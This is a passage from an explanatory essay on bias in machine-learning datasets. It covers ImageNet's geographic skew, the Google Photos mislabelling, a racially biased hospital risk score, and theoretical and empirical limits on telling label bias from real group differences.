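People can agree about every number in a dataset and still disagree about whether it is biased. The numbers may also be too little to tell historical bias from label bias. In the hiring example, women might have a recorded rate of 30% because raters misjudged them (label bias) or because employers had shut them out of the experience the job requires (historical bias). *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) gives the two kinds of bias separate parameters in its simulated data, while *ProbLog4Fairness* merges them where they affect the label, because they are mathematically equivalent there. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because better raters would help only with the misjudgement.

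### How history causes under-representation

History can also determine who gets into a dataset. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) lists historical bias among the causes of representation bias, so the two categories can overlap.

ImageNet is the best-documented case. Google researchers traced some of its images to their countries of origin, and *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 45% of those came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. These figures cover only the images that the team could locate, which may differ from the rest, though later writers, including Suresh and Guttag, apply the 45% to all of ImageNet. The team also located about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in the Open Images collection, and 60% of those came from six countries in North America and Europe.

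India could be under-represented without anyone deliberately excluding it. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) explains that the makers of most public image collections started with a list of English words and searched the web for pictures tagged with them. These searches would seldom find a photo tagged in Hindi. The collections therefore reflected the existing dominance of English online, and they would also reflect any past inequality in who owned a camera or had internet access.

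Shankar and colleagues tested the consequences by asking people in Hyderabad to find web pictures from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled their photos of bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the team checked which parts of the pictures had most influenced the classifier, it found the face highlighted in every case it examined, so unfamiliar clothing alone probably does not explain the error. The volunteers had used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the pictures that are hardest to classify.

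The gap remained in 2023. *GeoDE* (2023) used pictures of everyday objects from six regions to test CLIP and a model trained on part of ImageNet. Both models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on those from Africa, with a difference of more than 7 percentage points. The ImageNet model scored 69.9% on European pictures and 62.7% on African ones.

Colour film shows how history can affect the photographs themselves. For decades, photo laboratories adjusted their prints against a reference card, often known as a Shirley card, that showed a white woman. Settings that made her skin look right could leave a dark face with little visible detail, especially next to a light one. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme this is a fault in $r$, the function that records features, but it also means that a developer could collect equal numbers of photos of light-skinned and dark-skinned people and still have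 fewer clear examples of dark-skinned faces. By 2015 most new photos were digital, so film could have affected Google's system only through older, scanned pictures, and there is no evidence that it did.

### Which kind of bias Google Photos had

On the reported facts, the Google Photos error is primarily a case of representation bias. The former employees said the training set had too few photos of Black people and the system then failed on such photos, which matches both parts of the definition. Their complaint that too few employees had tried the feature also suggests evaluation bias, if staff trials count as a test. Zunger's remark about contrast and skin tones suggests a fault in $r$ may have contributed.

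The mislabelling would be historical bias in the strict sense only if the data linked Black people with gorillas in a way that perfect sampling would not have removed. Google took the training images for its 2013 system from the web, where racist captions could have created such a link. But neither Google nor its former employees have reported finding such captions.

The error is still historical in a wider sense. Past inequalities may well explain why the training set included so few Black people and why so few people noticed the error before release. History also explains why the label was an insult, and it would have been one even if the training data had contained no racist captions.

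## Why biased patterns look true

The former Google employees said that too few of their colleagues had tried the photo labeller before its release. More testing helps only if the tests can reveal the fault, and there is a general argument that with a biased pattern they often can't. It has four premises:

1. The pattern really is in the training data, so a model that learns it is doing its job.
2. The test set usually comes from the same source, so it contains the same pattern.
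3. The headline result is an average, which hardly moves when the model fails a small group.
4. The output often agrees with what people expect, so they have no reason to look further.

When all these premises hold, a developer can follow the usual routine carefully and still release a biased model. But each premise has exceptions, and people detect biased models through them.

### Patterns that really are in the data

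A word embedding that links "nurse" with women accurately reflects the text it was trained on. Removing a real pattern sometimes makes a model worse. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) gives the example of breast cancer, which is much more common in women, so a model that predicted equal rates for both sexes would be wrong.

Schools suspend or expel Black and Latino children more often than white children for similar behaviour. A model trained on these records can accurately predict who gets suspended while being wrong about who misbehaves. The difference between groups in the data is real, but it becomes misleading if the developer treats the suspension label as a measure of misbehaviour.

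Some model errors don't reflect a real pattern in the data. A model can pick up a coincidence from a handful of examples, but coincidences seldom recur in new cases, so a held-out test set usually exposes them. A model can also go wrong because it was trained on too few examples, which is how former Google employees explained the 2015 error, when Google Photos labelled photos of Black people "gorillas". That label was wrong even by the standard of Google's own labels, and a test with enough photos of Black people would have counted it as an error.

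### Tests from the same source

Labelled examples are expensive, so the held-out test set usually comes from the same shuffled collection as the training set. Any fault that runs through the whole collection therefore appears in both sets.

In the invented hiring data from the previous section, half of the women are suitable, but raters wrongly reject 40% of the suitable ones. A model that copied the raters exactly would score 100% on women when tested on a held-out part of the raters' records. A model that identified the suitable women without error would score 80%, because its decisions would differ from the raters' for the 20% of women they wrongly rejected. A developer who trusted this test would therefore choose the biased model.

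Hinnefeld and Mammo tried something similar with records on 129,993 Americans. Each record had a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated these scores as the truth, though they acknowledge that a model produced them. To create label bias, they recorded white people as likely to sign up if they scored at least 0.3, but Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. The unbiased version used 0.5 for everyone. They split each version into training and test sets, trained a model, and applied six fairness metrics, formulas for comparing a model's results between groups.

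When both groups had the same true rate, all six metrics correctly showed the unbiased version as the least biased. But in the original records, about 12% of Black people and 54% of white people scored above the 0.5 mark. With that difference, all six metrics showed bias even in the unbiased version, and most hardly changed when the researchers added the label bias. Comparing groups is therefore not enough to detect bias if the comparison relies on the same faulty labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of work at Facebook, points out that many popular fairness metrics assume the test set's labels are true, and that papers rarely measure whether those labels are biased.

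Developers can avoid the problem by testing on data from somewhere else, as did the researchers who collected photos from people in Hyderabad. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes a similar drop in systems that read facial expressions, which do worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. A test set of posed faces would hide this. A dataset can also be out of date. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) describes a study of a news-tagging classifier trained on New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. Test articles held back from the same archive would share its vocabulary and attitudes, but this year's news may not.

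When training and test data come from the same collection, testing reveals some faults more easily than others. If the collection has few photos of dark-skinned people but labels them correctly, the test set will also contain a few, and the model's mistakes on them will be counted. Those mistakes are still easy to miss in an average score.

### One figure for everybody

Suppose that 95% of test images come from a group on which a classifier is right 98% of the time, and 5% come from a group on which it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

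$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.931 + 0.035 = 0.966$$

or 96.6%. If it did as well on the smaller group as on the larger one, it would score 98%, so a gap of 28 percentage points costs it only 1.4 points overall. A rival classifier that was right 96% of the time for everybody would come second.

Improvements are just as hard to see. Raising the smaller group's accuracy from 70% to 80% would add half a point to overall accuracy, which is less than the typical sampling error of about 0.6 points on a test of 1,000 images.

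The average correctly estimates how many labels will be mistaken in total, but it doesn't show how the mistakes are divided between the groups. On 1,000 images the classifier makes 34 errors, 19 on the larger group's 950 images and 15 on the smaller group's 50. Anyone who looked at those 34 images could see that nearly half came from a group that supplies one image in 20. The average also hides less when the groups are of similar size. With half of the images from each, the same classifier would score 84%, and somebody would probably ask why. Reporting each group's results separately would show the difference directly, provided someone has recorded which group each image belongs to.

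### What people notice

People might catch what the test scores miss by looking at the training data. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested this in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, using three online experiments with a total of 769 participants. They showed each participant one of 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions, with training pictures of Black and white people.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a news release about the study, describes the three experiments. The first linked race with emotion, so that happy faces were mostly white and sad faces mostly Black. The second left a group out, for instance by showing only white faces in both categories. White people made up most of the sample in these two experiments. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five conditions:

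- happy faces white, sad faces Black
- happy faces Black, sad faces white
- all faces white
- all faces Black
- no link between race and emotion

According to the release's picture caption and an interview with Sundar in Rogers's *PSU study*, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black.

In each experiment, the researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most reported no bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Some participants also saw the system classify white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. People mostly began to notice bias only then, and they judged the system by its performance and ignored the training pictures. Even so, Sundar told Rogers that many attributed the errors to a one-time failure.

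Sundar offers two explanations. One is the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are neutral and don't make mistakes. The other is that participants were thinking about whether each face was happy or sad, not about the person's race. The results for Black participants fit the second explanation better. If they had trusted machines less, they should have reported more bias in every condition, not mainly in the one that showed their own group as unhappy.

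Judging a system by its performance makes sense because its outputs are what affect people, and a skewed training set doesn't always produce a skewed model. But this can miss a bias if the examples people see are skewed in the same way as the training set. Suppose all the white faces in a training set are happy and all the Black faces are sad, and the system learns to label faces by race alone. It will be right every time on pictures with the same skew, but only half the time on equal numbers of happy and sad faces from each group. A user who saw only the skewed pictures would think it worked perfectly, and so would a developer whose test set came from the same source.

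The study's question was about the system, not the pictures, so participants could have seen that every happy face was white without concluding that the system would treat anyone unfairly. Lima and colleagues (2025) argue that most people understand algorithms poorly, and that people need to know that algorithms learn from past human decisions before they can understand how an algorithm perpetuates injustice. If so, the participants may have been able to see the skew but lacked an explanation of how training works.

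The samples were also fairly small. If the 769 participants were spread evenly, each version would have had about 64, and each condition of the third experiment would have had only about 32 Black participants. The participants were laypeople judging a prototype with nothing at stake, and an engineer who knows about misleading correlations might do better. But the skew was extreme, and a real dataset with a 60–40 split would be much harder to judge by eye.

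Warnings can make people more aware of bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, tested a tool that advises people on how to word their requests to an AI image generator. According to Penn State (2026), it also warns them about bias in such systems. Among 344 users, those who were coached were more aware of algorithmic bias than those who weren't. But in five experiments with 2,994 American adults, reported in *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, awareness alone did not stop people from choosing images with stereotypes that seemed harmless. Offering fewer stereotypical images did reduce biased choices.

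Biased outputs don't match people's expectations when they are shocking. Alciné didn't need statistics to see that the Google Photos label "gorillas" was wrong. People are much less likely to complain about a page of search results in which 11% of the chief executives are women.

### The health-risk algorithm

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the label it was meant to predict and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers usually lack such data and can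 only guess why a company's system is biased.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

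The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. So even comparing the two groups revealed little wrong when the comparison was based on costs. An outside review by the Society of Actuaries of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, had the same limitation because it measured how accurately they predicted costs.

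The bias appeared when the team compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. If $R$ is the risk score, $C$ the cost of care and $H$ the number of chronic conditions, then

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

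where $E$ stands for the average. Both can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest many possible reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

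Obermeyer and colleagues accept that costs were a reasonable proxy for health needs. Sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. But the researchers argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on things like primary care, so total cost is a poor guide to who will benefit.

To estimate the effect on patients, the team simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. News stories often quote the 46.5% figure, but the researchers got it by swapping patients whose actual health they knew, while a hospital has to rely on predictions.

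In a more practical experiment, the team kept the training method but changed the label. They again left out race, training three models on two-thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
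|---|---|---|---|
| total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels would have been defensible, and the models' predictions were highly correlated, but predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

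Doctors could have corrected the score, because they saw more information about the patients the algorithm referred to them, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the people with the worst predicted health at each score.

### Why leaving out race doesn't remove the pattern

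The algorithm's makers had already taken the most obvious precaution by leaving out race. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and it has two weaknesses.

Other inputs can stand in for the missing one. An American's address is often a good guide to their race, and mortgage lenders once used postal codes for exactly this purpose, in a practice called redlining. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that past lenders approved 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. The groups are the same size, but 80% of A live in the north of a city and 80% of B in the south. A model that sees only the address learns an approval rate of 54% for the north and 36% for the south:

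$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54 \qquad 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

Its average prediction is then 50.4% for A and 39.6% for B. Leaving out the group has reduced the gap from 30 points to 10.8, though the model now also marks down members of A who live in the south. But most models have many inputs. If a combination of them identified the group correctly for 95% of people, rather than the 80% that address alone does here, the gap would be 24.3 points. Leaving out the group works well only when the other inputs are weakly related to it.

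The label can also contain the bias, even if nothing in the inputs reveals anyone's race. If a Black patient misses appointments because she has no transport, her record will show less treatment and lower costs than that of an equally ill patient who attends. The model will correctly predict that she will cost less next year, and it would give a white patient with the same record the same score. If Black patients face such obstacles more often, their scores will on average be too low for how ill they are. Adding race to the inputs wouldn't help while costs remained the label, because the model could use race to predict the lower spending more precisely.

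Removing every affected input isn't practical either. Kusner and Loftus note that in parole decisions, the number of previous offences may reflect biased policing, and conclude that researchers may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data. Removing race from the hospital's records would also have made the bias impossible to measure. Photo labellers usually have no race column to remove, but the images still show skin colour.

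### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Bakalar and colleagues call this kind of fix "simply better machine learning", because a company interested only in efficiency might also have made it. This was a trial on the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show which version hospitals later used.

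The paper doesn't name the algorithm's manufacturer, but New York's regulators identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth the day after the study came out, asking the company to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped companies would run basic audits before their products reached patients. More than four years later, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) said that such a flawed system had come into general use because "there was nobody watching".

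In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other covered organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but by then staff cuts and changing priorities had made enforcement "less clear", according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race.

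The rule, which CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces, requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so this duty could apply to it. A tool that used only diagnoses and past spending would fall outside the duty to identify, though it could underestimate Black patients' needs in the same way.

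## What the data alone cannot settle

Researchers found the bias in the hospital risk score by comparing patients' costs with their illnesses. Many datasets include only one such measure. Even an expert with all the data may then be unable to tell a biased record from a true difference between groups. Part of the reason is mathematical, so better analysis cannot fully solve the problem.

### Two assumptions about the record

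In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three things that are easy to confuse. The "construct space" holds what a decision-maker wants to know about people, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The "observed space" holds what somebody has measured, such as the applicant's score on a perseverance questionnaire. The "decision space" holds the outcomes, such as admission. A model uses observations to make decisions. Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who calls the decisions fair has to assume something about it.

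One possible assumption is that the record is faithful, or "what you see is what you get". For any two applicants $p$ and $q$,

$$|\,d(p,q) - \hat d(\hat p,\hat q)\,| \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ is how much they really differ in what matters, $\hat d$ is how much their records differ, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. A college that assumes this can take differences in grades and test scores at face value.

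The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that true ability has almost the same distribution in every group, so any gap in the record is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students. If so, a college would have a reason to doubt its record.

Both assumptions can be false, because a record can exaggerate a real difference. Suppose two groups truly average 60 and 55, but the test gives them 60 and 45. A college that trusts the test rates the second group 10 points too low. A college that assumes the groups are equal adds 15 points when it should add 10, and so treats the first group unfairly.

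The equal-groups assumption can also be read as a moral claim. A college may accept that applicants from poor schools know less on average, but decide not to penalize them for something they couldn't control. No measurement could refute that decision, because it is about what should count. Read as a factual claim, the assumption is either true or false, and we can ask whether the data show which.

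### A fair world and a biased process

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, turn this into a mathematical question. They imagine a fair world whose distribution $P$ nobody can see. A biased process distorts $P$ into $P_D$, the distribution of the data. Each person has features $X$, belongs to a group $A$, and has a label, which is + for the good outcome (say, "suitable for the job") and − for the bad one.

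They study biased labelling, which changes some people's labels but nothing else in their records, and selective sampling, which keeps the labels correct but leaves some people out of the dataset. In both cases, the chance that a person is affected depends only on their group and true label. In the simplest fair world, the same share of every group is suitable.

Selective sampling can always explain a gap between groups, however large. Let $s_a$ be how likely a suitable member of group $a$ is to get into the dataset, divided by how likely an unsuitable member is. The odds of a + label in the data are then the true odds multiplied by $s_a$:

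$$\frac{P_D(+\mid a)}{P_D(-\mid a)} = s_a \cdot \frac{P(+)}{P(-)}$$

The true odds are the same for men and women, so they cancel when one divides the men's equation by the women's:

$$\frac{P_D(+\mid \text{men})\,/\,P_D(-\mid \text{men})}{P_D(+\mid \text{women})\,/\,P_D(-\mid \text{women})} = \frac{s_{\text{men}}}{s_{\text{women}}}$$

The left-hand side is whatever the data show. Whatever that number is, some pair of sampling ratios will produce it.

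For example, suppose a company's records cover 1,000 men, 50% of them suitable, and 1,000 women, 30% of them suitable. There might really have been 1,400 women, half of them suitable, with 400 of the suitable ones missing from the records, perhaps because they had better offers and never applied. Or the true rate might be 30% for both sexes, and the records might leave out 667 unsuitable men. Or the records might be complete and correct.

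Neither more columns nor more rows collected in the same way would help. Under this kind of sampling, the suitable women who get into the records have the same mix of ages, degrees and experience as those who don't. A world with equal rates can therefore produce the whole dataset, including the gap.

Biased labelling is less flexible. Let $h$ be the share of suitable people in a group whom the raters mark +, and $f$ the share of unsuitable people whom they mark +, with $h$ larger than $f$. Among people with any given degree, the recorded share of + labels must lie between $f$ and $h$, because it is a mixture of the two. If the raters marked every man with a doctorate +, they can't have been failing suitable men at random. This limits the true share of suitable people, $p$, in each group:

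$$1-\frac{P_D(-\mid a)}{\max_x P_D(-\mid x,a)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{P_D(+\mid a)}{\max_x P_D(+\mid x,a)}$$

Here $\max_x$ picks out the degree with the highest recorded share of that label. Biased labelling of an equal-rates world could have produced the data if and only if the ranges for men and women overlap, because only then does a single $p$ fit both.

### Two datasets on degrees and sex

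Favier and colleagues apply this to two invented datasets. The table shows how many people with each degree have a + label, out of everyone with that degree.

| Degree | First dataset, men | First dataset, women | Second dataset, men | Second dataset, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
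| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

In the first dataset, the raters passed every man with a doctorate and no man with only a bachelor's degree. This rules out random mislabelling of men, so their true rate must be 71%. For women, the highest recorded rate is two-thirds, so the raters failed at most a third of the suitable women. The women's true rate is therefore at most $\tfrac{10}{37} \div \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{15}{37}$, or 41%, and cannot equal the men's.

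In the second dataset, the same formula puts the share of suitable men between 33% and 83% and the share of suitable women between 17% and 67%. The two shares could therefore be equal, at any value from 33% to 67%. For example, half of each sex could be suitable if the raters passed 7/9 of suitable men and 1/3 of unsuitable men, but only 2/3 of suitable women and 2/9 of unsuitable women. So biased labelling could explain the smaller gap in this dataset, but not the larger gap in the first.

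The conclusion reverses if we assume a different fair world, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable but may hold different degrees. (Favier and colleagues also call this "we're all equal", though it isn't Friedler and colleagues' assumption.) Biased labelling would then make the women's recorded rates a straight-line function of the men's. The first dataset fits this pattern because the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's at every degree, as it would be if the raters had failed a third of the suitable women. No straight line fits the second dataset, because the sexes have equal rates at two degrees and different rates at the third.

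Applying the other theorems as well gives the following list.

| Possible history | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, then biased labelling | ruled out | possible |
| Equal rates, then selective sampling | possible | possible |
| Equal chances at each degree, then biased labelling | possible | ruled out |
| Equal chances at each degree, then selective sampling | ruled out | ruled out |
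| No distortion at all | possible | possible |

These histories require different remedies. If the first dataset comes from equal chances and biased labelling, a developer should change five women's labels from − to +, two with master's degrees and three with doctorates. Women would still have a lower rate of + labels than men, because more than half of them have only a bachelor's degree. Whether that is unjust is a separate question. If the dataset comes from equal rates and selective sampling, its labels are all correct, but about 57 suitable women may be missing. If it is a faithful record, the developer has nothing to correct.

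The data exclude four of the ten combinations in the table. Three histories still fit each dataset, and the counts give no reason to prefer one over another, so choosing among them requires information from outside the data.

### Whether the model is too simple

Real discrimination seldom follows such simple rules. A rater may be harsher on women with children, or on women with doctorates. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such cases out to keep the mathematics manageable. They also admit that applying the theorems requires exact knowledge of $P_D$, which nobody has, and that some of the conditions are unrealistically strict.

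This objection is correct, but it weakens only the exclusions, not the main result. If raters' errors can depend on a woman's degree, 16 of the 27 women marked − in the first dataset might actually be suitable, including some with only a bachelor's degree. That would give women a true rate of 70%, close to the men's 71%, and one more suitable woman would raise their rate above the men's. Allowing more complicated kinds of bias can only increase the number of possible histories that fit the data.

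Even for the simple model, the proof has to assume that raters mark suitable people + more often than unsuitable ones. This is common sense, but without it the counts in the first dataset would also fit an implausible world in which 29% of each sex is suitable and the raters reversed every man's label.

The exclusions also depend on treating small counts as exact proportions. If raters generally passed 90% of men with doctorates, they would still pass all 21 men in a group that size about 11% of the time.

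A more practical objection is that a possible history may still be unlikely. If selective sampling produced the first dataset and men were sampled evenly, a suitable woman must have been only 15% as likely as an unsuitable one to be included. An employer might reasonably find that hard to believe, but that judgement would rest on what the employer knows about how people come to apply, which is not in the dataset.

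### Methods that detect label bias

Several research groups have published methods for finding label bias in a dataset. If any of these methods needed only the data, the argument so far would be wrong.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, replace the missing information with assumptions. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion chosen by the developer, such as equal rates, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. Their method then gives more weight to one group's positive examples and less to its negative ones, and retrains the model until it meets the criterion. This may recover the true rates if they were equal across groups, but if they differed, the method would correct for a bias that didn't exist.

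Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoid such an assumption. They trained a model and measured how much better it separated positive from negative cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. When they changed positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group, this difference grew on nearly all their datasets. They could see it grow because they had each dataset before and after the change. A developer has only one version, and a large difference might just mean that one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for how much bias is too much, and concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups.

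They also treat the original datasets as unbiased for the experiment. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) does the same with its real-world data. This is a reasonable way to study the effect of added errors, but it can't reveal errors already in the data.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for errors in the outlines that annotators draw around parts of a picture. Their method trains a model on some of the pictures, applies it to the others, and counts the pixels where the model's confident predictions differ from the annotator's outline. To test it, they shrank the outlines on some of the women's faces in a collection of 30,000 faces and left the men's alone. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, so the method had found the right group. When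 they shrank all of the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as correct.

A consistent error therefore looks like a rule. The method's results are also hard to interpret. Among 2,394 close-up pictures of skin lesions with no deliberately added errors, it flagged as suspect 27.2% of those on darker skin and 13.9% of those on lighter skin. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, but Parikh and colleagues say that differences in annotation style or in how hard the lesions were to outline may explain the result, and that nobody can tell without independently checked outlines.

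The most impressive figure comes from Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. They took almost 12,000 handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and relabelled 20% of the nines as "4". They then trained a small network on the result and calculated an influence score, which estimates how giving training image $j$ slightly more weight would change the loss on test image $k$:

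$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\,\nabla L_k^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j$$

Here $\epsilon_j$ is the extra weight. Each $\nabla L$ measures how the loss on one image responds to small changes in the network's adjustable numbers, and $H$ measures how the average loss curves around the trained values. A positive score means the training image makes the network worse at classifying the test image. The researchers averaged each training image's scores over all the test images the network got wrong. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the relabelled nines (roughly 1,070) and wrongly flagged only 0.40% of the other images (roughly 40).

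Jørgensen and colleagues changed labels only in the training set. The test images kept their true labels, and the method used this outside information to decide which of the network's answers were mistakes. If a fifth of the test nines had also been labelled "4", the network would often have classified those images as nines and been marked wrong. The training images that most increased its loss on those images would probably have been correctly labelled nines, so the method would have flagged correct labels as suspect.

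Digits are easy to label correctly because anyone can recognise a nine, but medical images are harder. When the team relabelled 20% of the positive cases in a set of chest X-rays, the relabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the other images. In one example, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. The calculation covered only the last layer of a larger network, which may partly explain this.

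*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives another sign of how much clean labels matter. It describes models that classify breast density from mammograms, with thresholds set to allow 10% false positives on a validation set. The same models produced different results for the subgroups depending on whether the validation labels were clean or biased.

### Where outside information comes from

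The most direct source of comparison is a better-measured outcome, such as the count of chronic conditions used for the hospital risk score. Bakalar and colleagues looked for bias in human-assigned labels by adapting signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well judges tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. They note that the method needs a source of truth for comparison. This second measure must also be free of the first one's fault. A developer who asks five more raters to mark the same resumes learns little if they all share the original raters' prejudice.

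A paired experiment can test the raters. Suppose a company gives its raters 200 resumes with a man's name on them, and gives similar raters the same 200 with a woman's name. If they pass 100 of the men and 60 of the women, the difference can't come from qualifications, which are identical. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies the same idea to models, comparing their predictions for male- and female-presenting versions of an application. Such an experiment shows how raters or models treat the two versions now, but not how earlier raters behaved or whether equal numbers of men and women are suitable.

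Knowing how people collected the data can also narrow the possibilities. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, and its system rated people of non-Dutch nationality as riskier. Favier and colleagues point out that the system's dataset relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report foreigners than Dutch neighbours for the same conduct, the data would contain too many foreign fraudsters, even if every recorded case were genuine. Anyone who knew about the tips could suspect this, though no column in the dataset would reveal it. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) offers a way to certify that a model is fair despite selection bias, using knowledge of how the data were collected.

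Where no such information exists, an analyst can still work out how much the conclusion depends on the missing facts. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this for tools that predict whether someone will commit another crime. The data record arrests, which are an imperfect guide to offences. Suppose police rearrest 40% of one group and 30% of another. If they catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, and arrest no innocent people, then half of each group reoffended. On two real datasets, Fogliato and colleagues found that even small biases in the arrest records could call an analysis into question. An analyst who doesn't know how often police catch reoffenders in each group can at least report how large a difference between the groups' rates would overturn the result.

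## How patterns in web images pass into models

Researchers often can't tell from the counts in a dataset why a gap exists, but they can still measure how much of it a model picks up. Image-text models such as CLIP suit this work because some were trained on public collections of web images that outsiders can examine.

### From captions to associations

Suppose a training batch includes a photo of a woman with the caption "nurse on the night shift". Training moves the photo slightly closer to that caption and further from the others in the batch. The network uses the same adjustable numbers for every picture, so this also moves other photos of women a little closer to the word "nurse". When the nurse caption is in a batch with a photo of a man, it is usually a wrong match for that photo, so training pushes the two apart.

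If women's pictures come with the word more often than men's do, these pulls and pushes don't cancel out. They balance when the model's scores match how often each kind of picture and caption really occur together. For an ideal network trained on large batches, this means

$$\frac{\cos(v(x), t(c))}{\tau} \approx \log \frac{P(x,c)}{P(x)\,P(c)} + k$$

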